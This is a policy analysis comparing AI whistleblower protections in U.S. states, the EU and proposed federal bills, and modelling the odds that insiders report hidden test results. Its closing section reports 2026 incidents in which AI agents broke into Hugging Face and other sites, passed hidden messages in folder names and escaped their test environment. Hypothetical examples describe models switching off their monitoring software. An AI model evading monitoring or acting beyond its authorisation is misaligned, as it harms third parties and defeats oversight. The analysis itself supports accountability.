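Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's section on whistleblowers and adds the Illinois emergency management agency to the list of bodies that can receive reports. It leaves out California's contributing-factor test and its provisions for legal fees and injunctions, and creates no private right to sue.

An employee in Illinois would use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader than California's SB 53. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law or a minimum number of victims. An engineer in Chicago with no safety duties could therefore report a model that might kill ten people, while the same engineer in San Francisco couldn't rely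 on SB 53 to do so. California's law therefore doesn't seem to be the best in the country for every employee.

The Illinois act also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith. Most of the neighbouring paragraphs specify who must receive the report, such as an agency or a supervisor, but this one doesn't. Read literally, it could protect an employee who takes evidence to a journalist or an outside safety group. A court might reject that reading, but no court can consider it until the law takes effect.

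Connecticut offers weaker protection, partly because of the law's wording. A section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars a frontier developer from having a policy or contract that lets managers retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't expressly forbid the retaliation itself. A company with no such policy could fire an employee for reporting and argue that it had complied. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's summary for legislators, also titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), describes the section as a ban on disciplining or penalising these employees, so legislators may have thought they were passing something stronger.

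Connecticut also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. Its definition covers a model that helps with weapons or carries out cyberattacks or crimes without supervision, but not one that merely evades its developer's control. Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to set up an anonymous internal channel, and they must give employees who use it "reasonable" updates rather than monthly ones. The attorney general can seek a court order and a penalty, payable to the state, of up to $1,000 per violation, which is what Foot Locker paid the SEC for each of its agreements.

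In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, the Connecticut Business and Industry Association objected to adding AI-specific duties to existing employment law. The association has a point about violations of law, since an older state statute already lets employees sue a company that punishes them for reporting a violation to a public body. But that statute does little for someone who warns about a danger that breaks no law.

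### New York's appeal to AI workers

New York has no special law for AI whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes an early version of the state's AI safety law that would have punished retaliation with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. Legislators dropped that section before passing the bill in June 2025, so AI workers rely on section 740 of the Labor Law.

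Section 740 is unusually generous. Since 2022 it has covered individual contractors as well as current and former employees. It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions, for instance if they reasonably fear that the company will destroy evidence. They have two years to sue, compared with 90 days to complain under AIR21.

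On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices, without naming any company. Anyone with inside knowledge can report anonymously through a secure website, according to FingerLakes1.com's staff report, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office can use these reports to enforce the state's data-security law and federal law against hacking. From January 2027, it can also enforce the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

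The appeal created no new right and offers no money. It does give workers a named recipient for their reports and shows that an official with power to sue wants to hear from them. A law firm writing on Mondaq advises companies to expect more reports, check their internal reporting channels and train managers not to retaliate. If the appeal prompts companies to take these steps, it could have some effect even if few people use the website.

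James's office also needs people who can judge what it receives. On November 17 it announced a dedicated AI unit, apparently the first in any state, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The office was still trying to hire lawyers for the unit, which will also advise its other divisions on technology. Lawyers can recognise a false statement but would need scientists to judge whether a biological test was sound.

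### Europe's broader protection

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A worker can report inside the company, to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025.

The directive covers nearly everyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and the staff of suppliers. It also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker can go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. California's act has no similar protection for public disclosures.

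The burden of proof also favours the worker. She need only show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds for its actions.

The laws in New York and Illinois protect reports of dangers even when no rule has been broken, but the directive protects only reports of breaches. The difference may be small for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignored a dangerous result could be breaching that duty.

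The directive is less useful to employees in California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters. One who writes to the AI Office may give it valuable information, but if she were fired for it, she would probably struggle to get her job back under a European country's law.

### Work on federal contracts

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code also protects employees of AI developers that are federal contractors, subcontractors or grant recipients. These companies may not retaliate against employees who report gross mismanagement of a contract or grant, gross waste of federal money, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The text doesn't expressly require the danger to come from the contract work, though a court could read it to require that.

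The employee can tell a member of Congress, an inspector general, an official who oversees the contract, a law-enforcement agency or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation isn't named on the list. If her employer retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency refuses relief or takes too long, she can sue and ask for a jury. Her employer can't make her give up these rights in a contract.

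Section 4712 also uses the easier test of causation that the Second Circuit contrasted with Sarbanes-Oxley in Trevor Murray's case. Under this test, the decision-maker's knowledge of the report and the timing of the employer's action can be enough to show that the report was a contributing factor.

A statute similar to Section 4712 covers Pentagon contracts, including those AI developers have signed since 2025. Section 4712 excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies in many circumstances, so an employee on classified projects needs specialist advice before she tells anyone outside the company.

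### What the companies promise

Some companies have offered more than the law requires. After the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that provides an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies.

Anthropic included a similar promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Employees could anonymously tell the executive in charge of the policy that the company wasn't following it. If a report concerned that executive, it could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to hide the existence of non-disparagement agreements or use them to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

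Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff and prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, as are Meta and Microsoft, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires their audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. That requirement doesn't cover complaints about dangerous models.

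The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The other companies' policies may have been good, but outsiders couldn't check them. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel, but not to publish the rules for it.

A published policy is also weak evidence of how a company handles reports. According to House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives before the Hugging Face break-in, but they were apparently brushed off. A group of state attorneys general has sent OpenAI a letter calling on it to protect its employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

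Better evidence would include how many people use each channel, how long investigations take, and how many of those who report are still employed a year later. The companies could publish these figures without revealing anything about their models.

### A result left out of a report

Suppose a large AI developer hires a biologist as an independent contractor to help its evaluation team. In March 2027 he runs a test in which a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The company releases the model with a public report that calls its biological tests reassuring and doesn't mention his. He emails the team's leader, gets no answer and writes to the state's attorney general. A week later the company ends his contract.

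If he works in San Francisco, SB 53 probably covers the content of his report, because he has reasonable cause to think that the model poses a catastrophic risk, and the public report may be materially misleading. If the team had discarded his test because of a genuine error, the company may have broken no rule, but a reasonable belief could still protect him.

It is harder to say whether SB 53 protects him, because it covers employees and his contract calls him a contractor. He could argue that the label is wrong, because California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove otherwise, and testing models is part of this company's ordinary business. But the presumption has exceptions for some professionals, so he might spend a year litigating his status before a judge considered his dismissal. A permanent employee who sent the same two emails would not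 have this dispute.

In New York, section 740 would cover him as an individual contractor. He told the team's leader before he wrote to the attorney general, so he has probably met the requirement to notify the company first. In Illinois and Connecticut, he would again have to show that he counted as an employee. In Connecticut, his warning about the danger might also lose its protection once he took it outside the company.

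His position would probably be strongest in Paris. The directive expressly covers contractors, and the company would have to prove it had a justified reason to end his work. If he reasonably believed that the released model posed an imminent danger, he might even have been able to go to a newspaper.

The federal contractor law would protect him only if the company worked under a federal contract or grant and a court treated him as an employee of the company or one of its subcontractors. Even then, he would be safer reporting to a member of Congress than to a state attorney general, because the law would cover a report to the attorney general only if that office counted as a law-enforcement agency under the statute.

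### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

The company's reason for acting, which is taken as known in the contractor's case, is often the main dispute in practice. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed its plan, which Sam Altman announced in October 2025, to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account.

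OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. The company says that her departure was unrelated to her views on ChatGPT's "adult mode" or any other issue she raised, and that she made valuable contributions. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) adds that she had set up a mentoring group for women at the company, and that an advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the feature.

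Her objection probably wasn't a protected disclosure. SB 53 had been in force for only a few days, and erotic conversations with adults aren't a catastrophic risk. She might have had a claim if she had warned that the feature would break a law, such as one that protects children, but the published accounts don't show that she did.

Even if the law had protected her objection, she would have to show that it contributed to her dismissal. A court would want to know who made the decision, whether they knew about her objection, and when the colleague complained. It could also look at how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of discrimination and other people who opposed the feature. None of this information is public. The timing would help her if managers had ignored the complaint for months and acted on it only after she opposed the feature, but it would help OpenAI if they had begun to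 investigate before she objected.

Both sides could also be partly right. A colleague might sincerely complain about an executive, and managers who already found her troublesome might take the complaint more seriously than they otherwise would. Under the contributing-factor test, the executive could then win even though the complaint was genuine, unless OpenAI proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed a supporter of the feature for the same conduct.

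The three researchers fired in October believe that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, but the company's explanation for the firings includes their contacts with outsiders. A court would therefore focus largely on what they disclosed and whether any law protected it. In Beiermeister's case, by contrast, the alleged misconduct is unrelated to her objection, so a court would have to determine her managers' motives.

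## Proposed federal protection and rewards for AI employees

An AI employee's protection now depends on where she works, what her job is and sometimes whether her contract calls her an employee. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would set a national minimum for these protections. Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people who report dangerous AI to the government or inside their company, but would not pay them an award.

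### What an employee could report

The bill covers two kinds of report. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. For example, an engineer could report that contractors were able to copy a leading model's weights, even if nobody had copied them.

The other kind of report concerns an "AI violation". This can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to people's health or safety, or to national security. An employee who reasonably believed there was a violation is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

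The bill would protect many more people than California's SB 53, which gives special protection only to safety staff at frontier developers. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, whatever the size of the company or its models. For example, it would protect a nurse who reported that her hospital had ignored a dangerous fault in its diagnostic software.

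Employees could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report inside the company to a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and outside safety groups. It may also leave out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the Center tests models but is not a regulator. An engineer who finds that an unreleased model could help a beginner make a virus would therefore be safer reporting the result to a member of Congress as well as to the Center.

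She might also have trouble with trade-secret law. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, and the federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover her result, so her company could argue that disclosing it was illegal.

### From dismissal to federal court

Suppose the company fires the engineer on June 1. The bill borrows AIR21's contributing-factor test and its procedure, so she would first complain to the Labor Department. She would probably have to file by August 30, because that procedure includes a 90-day deadline. If she files on June 10 and has no final decision by December 7, 180 days later, she can go to federal court and ask for a jury, which aviation workers can't do.

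The bill's six-year limit applies to the court case, and a whistleblower must complain to the Labor Department before going to court. The Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but an employee who relied on that could miss the shorter deadline for the Labor Department complaint.

S. 1792 omits a useful part of the aviation system. Under AIR21, the Labor Department passes a worker's safety allegations to the FAA. The bill would require notice only to the employer and anyone else named in the complaint, so no safety agency would learn of the virus result through the engineer's retaliation case.

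A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require her to go through private arbitration before seeking relief.

Double back pay may be worth less than it seems at an AI company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The law is unsettled on whether unvested equity counts as back pay, and a California appeals court has held that stock options are not wages. If *T* is an engineer's total yearly pay and *e* is the fraction she receives in equity, double back pay without the equity comes to

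2 × (1 − *e*) × *T*.

When *e* is 50%, this equals *T*, so the doubling only replaces what she lost. When *e* is 57%, she gets about $479,000 for each year in which she lost $557,000.

### When no law has been broken

The protection for reports of danger matters most where the law lags behind technology. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts ruled on it, slightly different services had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. An employee who finds a new kind of danger in an AI model may likewise have no clear law to cite.

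Congress has long protected federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. When Congress was writing the original law in 1978, a Senate committee said the law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained that the agency wasn't doing enough for the environment.

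The courts have since applied the standard to less dramatic dangers than a reactor. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, told the Washington Post that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway with too few patrols. The Interior Department fired her. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. It ruled for her in 2010, and she got her job back the next year.

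Sayidali and colleagues conclude that courts don't require a catastrophe, and they think the standard suits uncertain AI risks better than SB 53's higher threshold. The engineer's virus result would probably meet the lower standard if her test was sound, because someone could misuse the model soon after its release and kill many people. The company could still dispute how likely this was, for instance by pointing to safeguards it planned to add.

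A warning about later models would be harder to defend. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 2% chance that models due in three years will escape their developer's control and kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is

0.02 × 10,000 = 200 deaths.

But the Federal Circuit did not simply multiply probability by harm. The low probability and the distant date would both count against the researcher. Her 2% estimate is also a personal judgment, and another expert might put the probability at zero. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

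She would have a better chance if she reported something she had observed, for instance that the current model switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 100 tests. That report would be specific, even if the danger may be years away. The bill might also help her a little by covering dangers that AI "may pose", and courts would not have to interpret a new law exactly as they interpret the one for federal employees.

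Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that her company had handled it badly, which no comparable federal law requires. The company could cite almost any response, even a superficial one, to argue that the law didn't protect her. They slightly overstate the burden, because she would only need to reasonably believe that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly.

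The wording could still leave employees who report promptly unprotected. If the engineer finds the virus result on Monday and writes to Congress on Tuesday, her company has hardly had time to respond, so its inaction may not count as a failure. If she waits a month while managers ignore her, her case is stronger, but Congress learns of the danger a month later. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would protect her even if she wrote on Tuesday. It would also protect employees who report dangers that their company is already managing well, which would give officials more work but do little harm to the company.

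### The bill's progress and its opponents

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee that handles labour law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House on the same day, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. The following month, 22 advocacy groups urged the Senate committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support S. 1792, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

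In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500, so the attempt evidently failed.

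Public criticism of the bill has been mild. As of mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial opposition from industry, perhaps because the bill only requires companies not to punish whistleblowers. Bullock told Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* podcast that he saw no downside to the bill, except perhaps that it didn't go far enough.

Companies could reasonably worry that a disgruntled employee would use the law to take technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company. The bill might draw more opposition if employers outside the technology industry noticed how broad it is, since nearly any business that uses AI could face a claim.

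Doubts about passing any AI legislation have probably hurt the bill more. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the session after them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

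*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. If S. 1792 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to introduce it again. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and it was unclear whether it would include the whistleblower amendment.

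### Whistleblower clauses in rival bills

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues welcome them but think S. 1792 is stronger.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was later split into separate bills, and its rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act. The act would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews.

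These duties could help whistleblowers as much as a clause written to protect them. If federal law required a company to report an incident and the company did not, an employee could report that failure under S. 1792 as a violation of federal law, without having to argue about how likely or imminent the harm was.

But the June draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the plan would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal. SB 53 contains both safety rules and whistleblower protection, so an employee could lose state rights and get weaker federal ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thinks its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall. Lau and colleagues report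 that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the Act itself. S. 1792 wouldn't override any state law.

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, test their models for serious risks and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, so it would not help the nurse or an engineer at a small start-up. The draft is private, so outsiders can't compare its whistleblower clause with Grassley's word for word. It too would override some state AI laws, including those on incident reporting.

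### Gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues find three gaps in the federal proposals. The first is that the proposals help only people who have already spoken up. S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still ask staff to sign one. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reports even when unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which penalises companies for the agreement itself.

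The second gap is that the bill protects only people whom a company pays, but some of the most useful testing comes from unpaid academics and independent groups. A company can respond to an unwelcome result by cutting off their access. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but not academics who examine public models on their own. Companies might also invite fewer testers if each one gained a right to sue.

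The third gap is equity. AI employees often depend on their company to arrange a sale of their shares, so the company can threaten their savings, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements, as well as their jobs. S. 1792 already forbids a company to discriminate "in any other manner", and a court might well apply that to cancelled shares. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to remove the doubt.

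Gitau and colleagues point out that foreign employees' right to stay in the United States may depend on their employer. A worker on an H-1B visa, the most common kind at these companies, generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. But she couldn't take her case to court until 180 days after complaining to the Labor Department. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work temporarily while her complaint is pending.

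They also want courts to presume, as California law already does, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. They would protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Bullock and Arnold, by contrast, think it sensible to protect reports of danger only when they are made to officials or people inside the company, because companies have secrets worth protecting.

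### Awards when there may be no fine

Few published proposals would pay employees for reporting AI dangers. An employee can already earn a reward if the danger involves securities fraud or false claims for government money, but most dangers involve neither. Congress could copy the SEC's formula and pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any sanctions. They would receive nothing, however, for reporting a danger that no law forbids, because there would be no sanctions.

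Paying whistleblowers a share of penalties can work for safety where companies have a duty to disclose. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told American car-safety officials that the company was handling engine defects improperly. Officials could penalise Hyundai and its affiliate Kia over their slow recalls because the law required them to report safety defects promptly. Both companies paid penalties, and in 2021 the government awarded Kim more than $24 million under a law that rewards car-industry whistleblowers in this way.

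AI developers could face similar penalties. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). If a company hid an incident for 60 days and paid the maximum fine, an SEC-style award would be between $6 million and $18 million. But an employee who knew about the incident would gain $100,000 to $300,000 for each day she delayed reporting it. Congress would need to reduce the award if she delayed, or base it on the penalty owed on the day she learned of the incident.

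**Fixed payments.** A government could instead pay a set amount for a useful warning, whether or not it led to a fine. Britain's competition authority does something close to this for tips about cartels, with discretionary rewards of up to £250,000. The difficulty for AI is deciding which warnings deserve payment. If an agency paid $500,000 for each report it judged credible, a weak report with a 2% chance of fooling its experts would be worth

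0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

to the person who sent it. That could attract a flood of reports. Yet the payment would be less than a third of the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose at OpenAI. An agency could judge claims more easily if it paid only for documents showing that a company had hidden a result.

A compensation fund could cover whistleblowers' lost pay, equity and legal fees, and pay nothing to those who suffered no loss. People would then have little reason to invent dangers, and the agency would not have to put a price on information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, already offers grants for legal defence. A public fund could pay much more, but it might make retaliation cheaper for companies unless it recovered the money from them. It could also run out of money, since $50 million would compensate only 29 people who each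 lost as much as Kokotajlo expected to lose.

The CFTC had a similar problem in 2021, when a single award threatened to exhaust the fund that also paid for its whistleblower office. Congress had to set aside separate money to keep the office running. Grassley introduced another bill in July 2026 to stabilize the program in the long term, according to Capitol Releases (2026).

Gitau and colleagues briefly suggest accelerated vesting, the closest thing to an award in the published proposals for AI. An employee who proved retaliation would immediately receive shares that she would otherwise have earned over several years. If she had $1.5 million in unvested shares when the company fired her, she would receive them all. Gitau and colleagues compare this incentive to the SEC's awards, but an employee who reported a danger and kept her job would gain nothing. The accelerated shares would also be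 in the company the employee had accused, so the more damaging her report, the less they might be worth.

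## How far insider reports can replace disclosure by AI companies

The whistleblower laws described so far allow employees to report dangers but don't require them to. A government that wants to hear about every serious incident has to require companies to report them. California and the European Union already do, and Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027. The incidents that came to light in 2026 suggest that insiders don't report dangers reliably enough to replace these requirements, though the incidents also show that companies disclose late and selectively.

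### What companies must report

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. In Illinois, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, according to National Law Review.

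Both states count a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so an incident in which a model escaped from a test and hacked another company might not qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. It may also miss unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, whereas an internal research model did most of the work when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable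 anyway but that future incidents may not be. (A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which may have brought the break-in under the act.)

OpenAI made its own promises in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published in September 2026 with six reports of its models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assess whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones.

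### One omission, two sources

Suppose a company tests a new model 400 times. In three of the tests the model switches off the software that monitors it, and the company leaves those three out of its quarterly summary to California.

The company could have given the state all 400 results, along with the instructions and safeguards it used in each test. If every developer did this each quarter in the same format, officials could compare companies and notice trends. A researcher on the project can't provide that, and may have seen only 20 of the tests. But if those 20 include the three failures, she can supply exactly what the company withheld, perhaps with the emailed instruction to her team to leave them out.

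When no employee reports a problem, officials can't tell whether the model is safe or employees are afraid to report. A complete set of test results would give them useful information even if all the results were reassuring.

The researcher can write to officials on the day of the third failure. The company's deadline doesn't start until it discovers an incident, and its managers may spend weeks deciding whether an incident has occurred. In practice, most insiders seem to raise a problem with their employer first, so they lose much of this time advantage.

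A company knows far more than a single employee about how a failure came about. For instance, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in reconstructs how its agents passed messages to one another in folder names. An employee on one team could hardly have pieced the whole episode together. But she could tell officials which records to ask for, which they often don't know.

Officials shouldn't simply trust either the company's summary or the researcher's report. The company chose what to put in its summary, and the researcher may have misread a test or used an old version of the model. If officials can demand the company's logs, they can look up her three tests, which they wouldn't have known to look for without her report.

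A company can usually protect sensitive details better than an employee can. Before the break-in, OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI privately reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on July 6, which gave JFrog a chance to fix it. If an employee had described the flaw to a newspaper in June, hackers might have learned how to use it. A report to an agency carries less risk, as long as the agency can keep it secret.

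### The odds that somebody reports

Suppose *n* people know about the three omitted tests, and each reports them to a regulator in time with probability *q*. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody reports is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1%, this comes to about 39% when 50 people know and 5% when only five do.

The regulator also has to act on the report. If the probability that it does is 50%, the company's chance of getting caught is about 20% with 50 witnesses and 2.5% with five.

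Now suppose that disclosing the three tests would cost the company *C*, perhaps because it would delay the model's release. If the company hides them and gets caught, it loses *S* in fines, lawsuits and cancelled contracts. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

*r* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] × *S* > *C*.

Suppose *C* is $10 million and *S* is $100 million. With 50 witnesses, the company can expect to lose about $20 million by hiding the results, so it discloses them. If there are only five, the expected loss falls to about $2.5 million and the company hides them. It switches to disclosure at 23 witnesses. A company that wants to hide a result can therefore make a report much less likely by keeping the result within a small team, which it may have good security reasons to do anyway.

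Those sums are invented, but California law caps one part of *S*, the fine, at $1 million per violation. The fine applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. If the fine were the only penalty, the company in the example would hide the results even if it were certain to get caught.

Rewards and protection from retaliation mainly work by raising *q*, the chance that any one team member reports. If *q* rose from 1% to 5%, the chance of a report from a team of five would rise from 5% to 23%. The company's chance of getting caught would then be about 11%, just enough to make it disclose. Research on fraud suggests that rewards can raise *q*, but nobody has measured it among AI researchers.

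The formula's weakest assumption is that employees decide independently. They have the same managers, similar confidentiality terms and shares in the same company. If the company fires one outspoken researcher, the others hear about it. Each may also do nothing because they expect a colleague to report.

Suppose that in nine companies out of ten the staff are too frightened for anyone to report, while in the tenth each person reports with probability 10%. The average *q* is still 1%. But with 50 witnesses the chance of a report is now

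0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 10%,

down from 39%. With five witnesses it barely changes, from 5% to 4%. Shared fear therefore does most damage where a large number of witnesses would otherwise seem reassuring. If the company can't tell which kind of staff it has, it can expect to lose only about $5 million by hiding the results, so it hides them even from a regulator that 50 people could have told.

Employees can also encourage one another, as the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024 may have done. A second witness makes the first more believable, which raises *r*, but someone still has to be willing to report first.

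### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies admitted that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on other people's computers. Seven cases that became public that year give a rough idea of who tells the public about such incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model put a file online so that it could cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | September 16 | OpenAI |
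| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry | May | Unclear | September 11 | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German website | May 11 to July 2 | Weeks before September 4 | September 4 | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20, after warning signs on May 26 and June 27 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, the victim |
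| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare site | Unclear | Unclear | September 23 | The press |
| OpenAI's agents probed U.S. government websites | Summer | Unclear | By September 25 | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had found an unintended way onto the internet by May 26, and a team at the company noticed some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't have to stop.

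Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. It had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI apparently didn't know either. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about it. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were behind the break-in. OpenAI (2026) made this public the next day.

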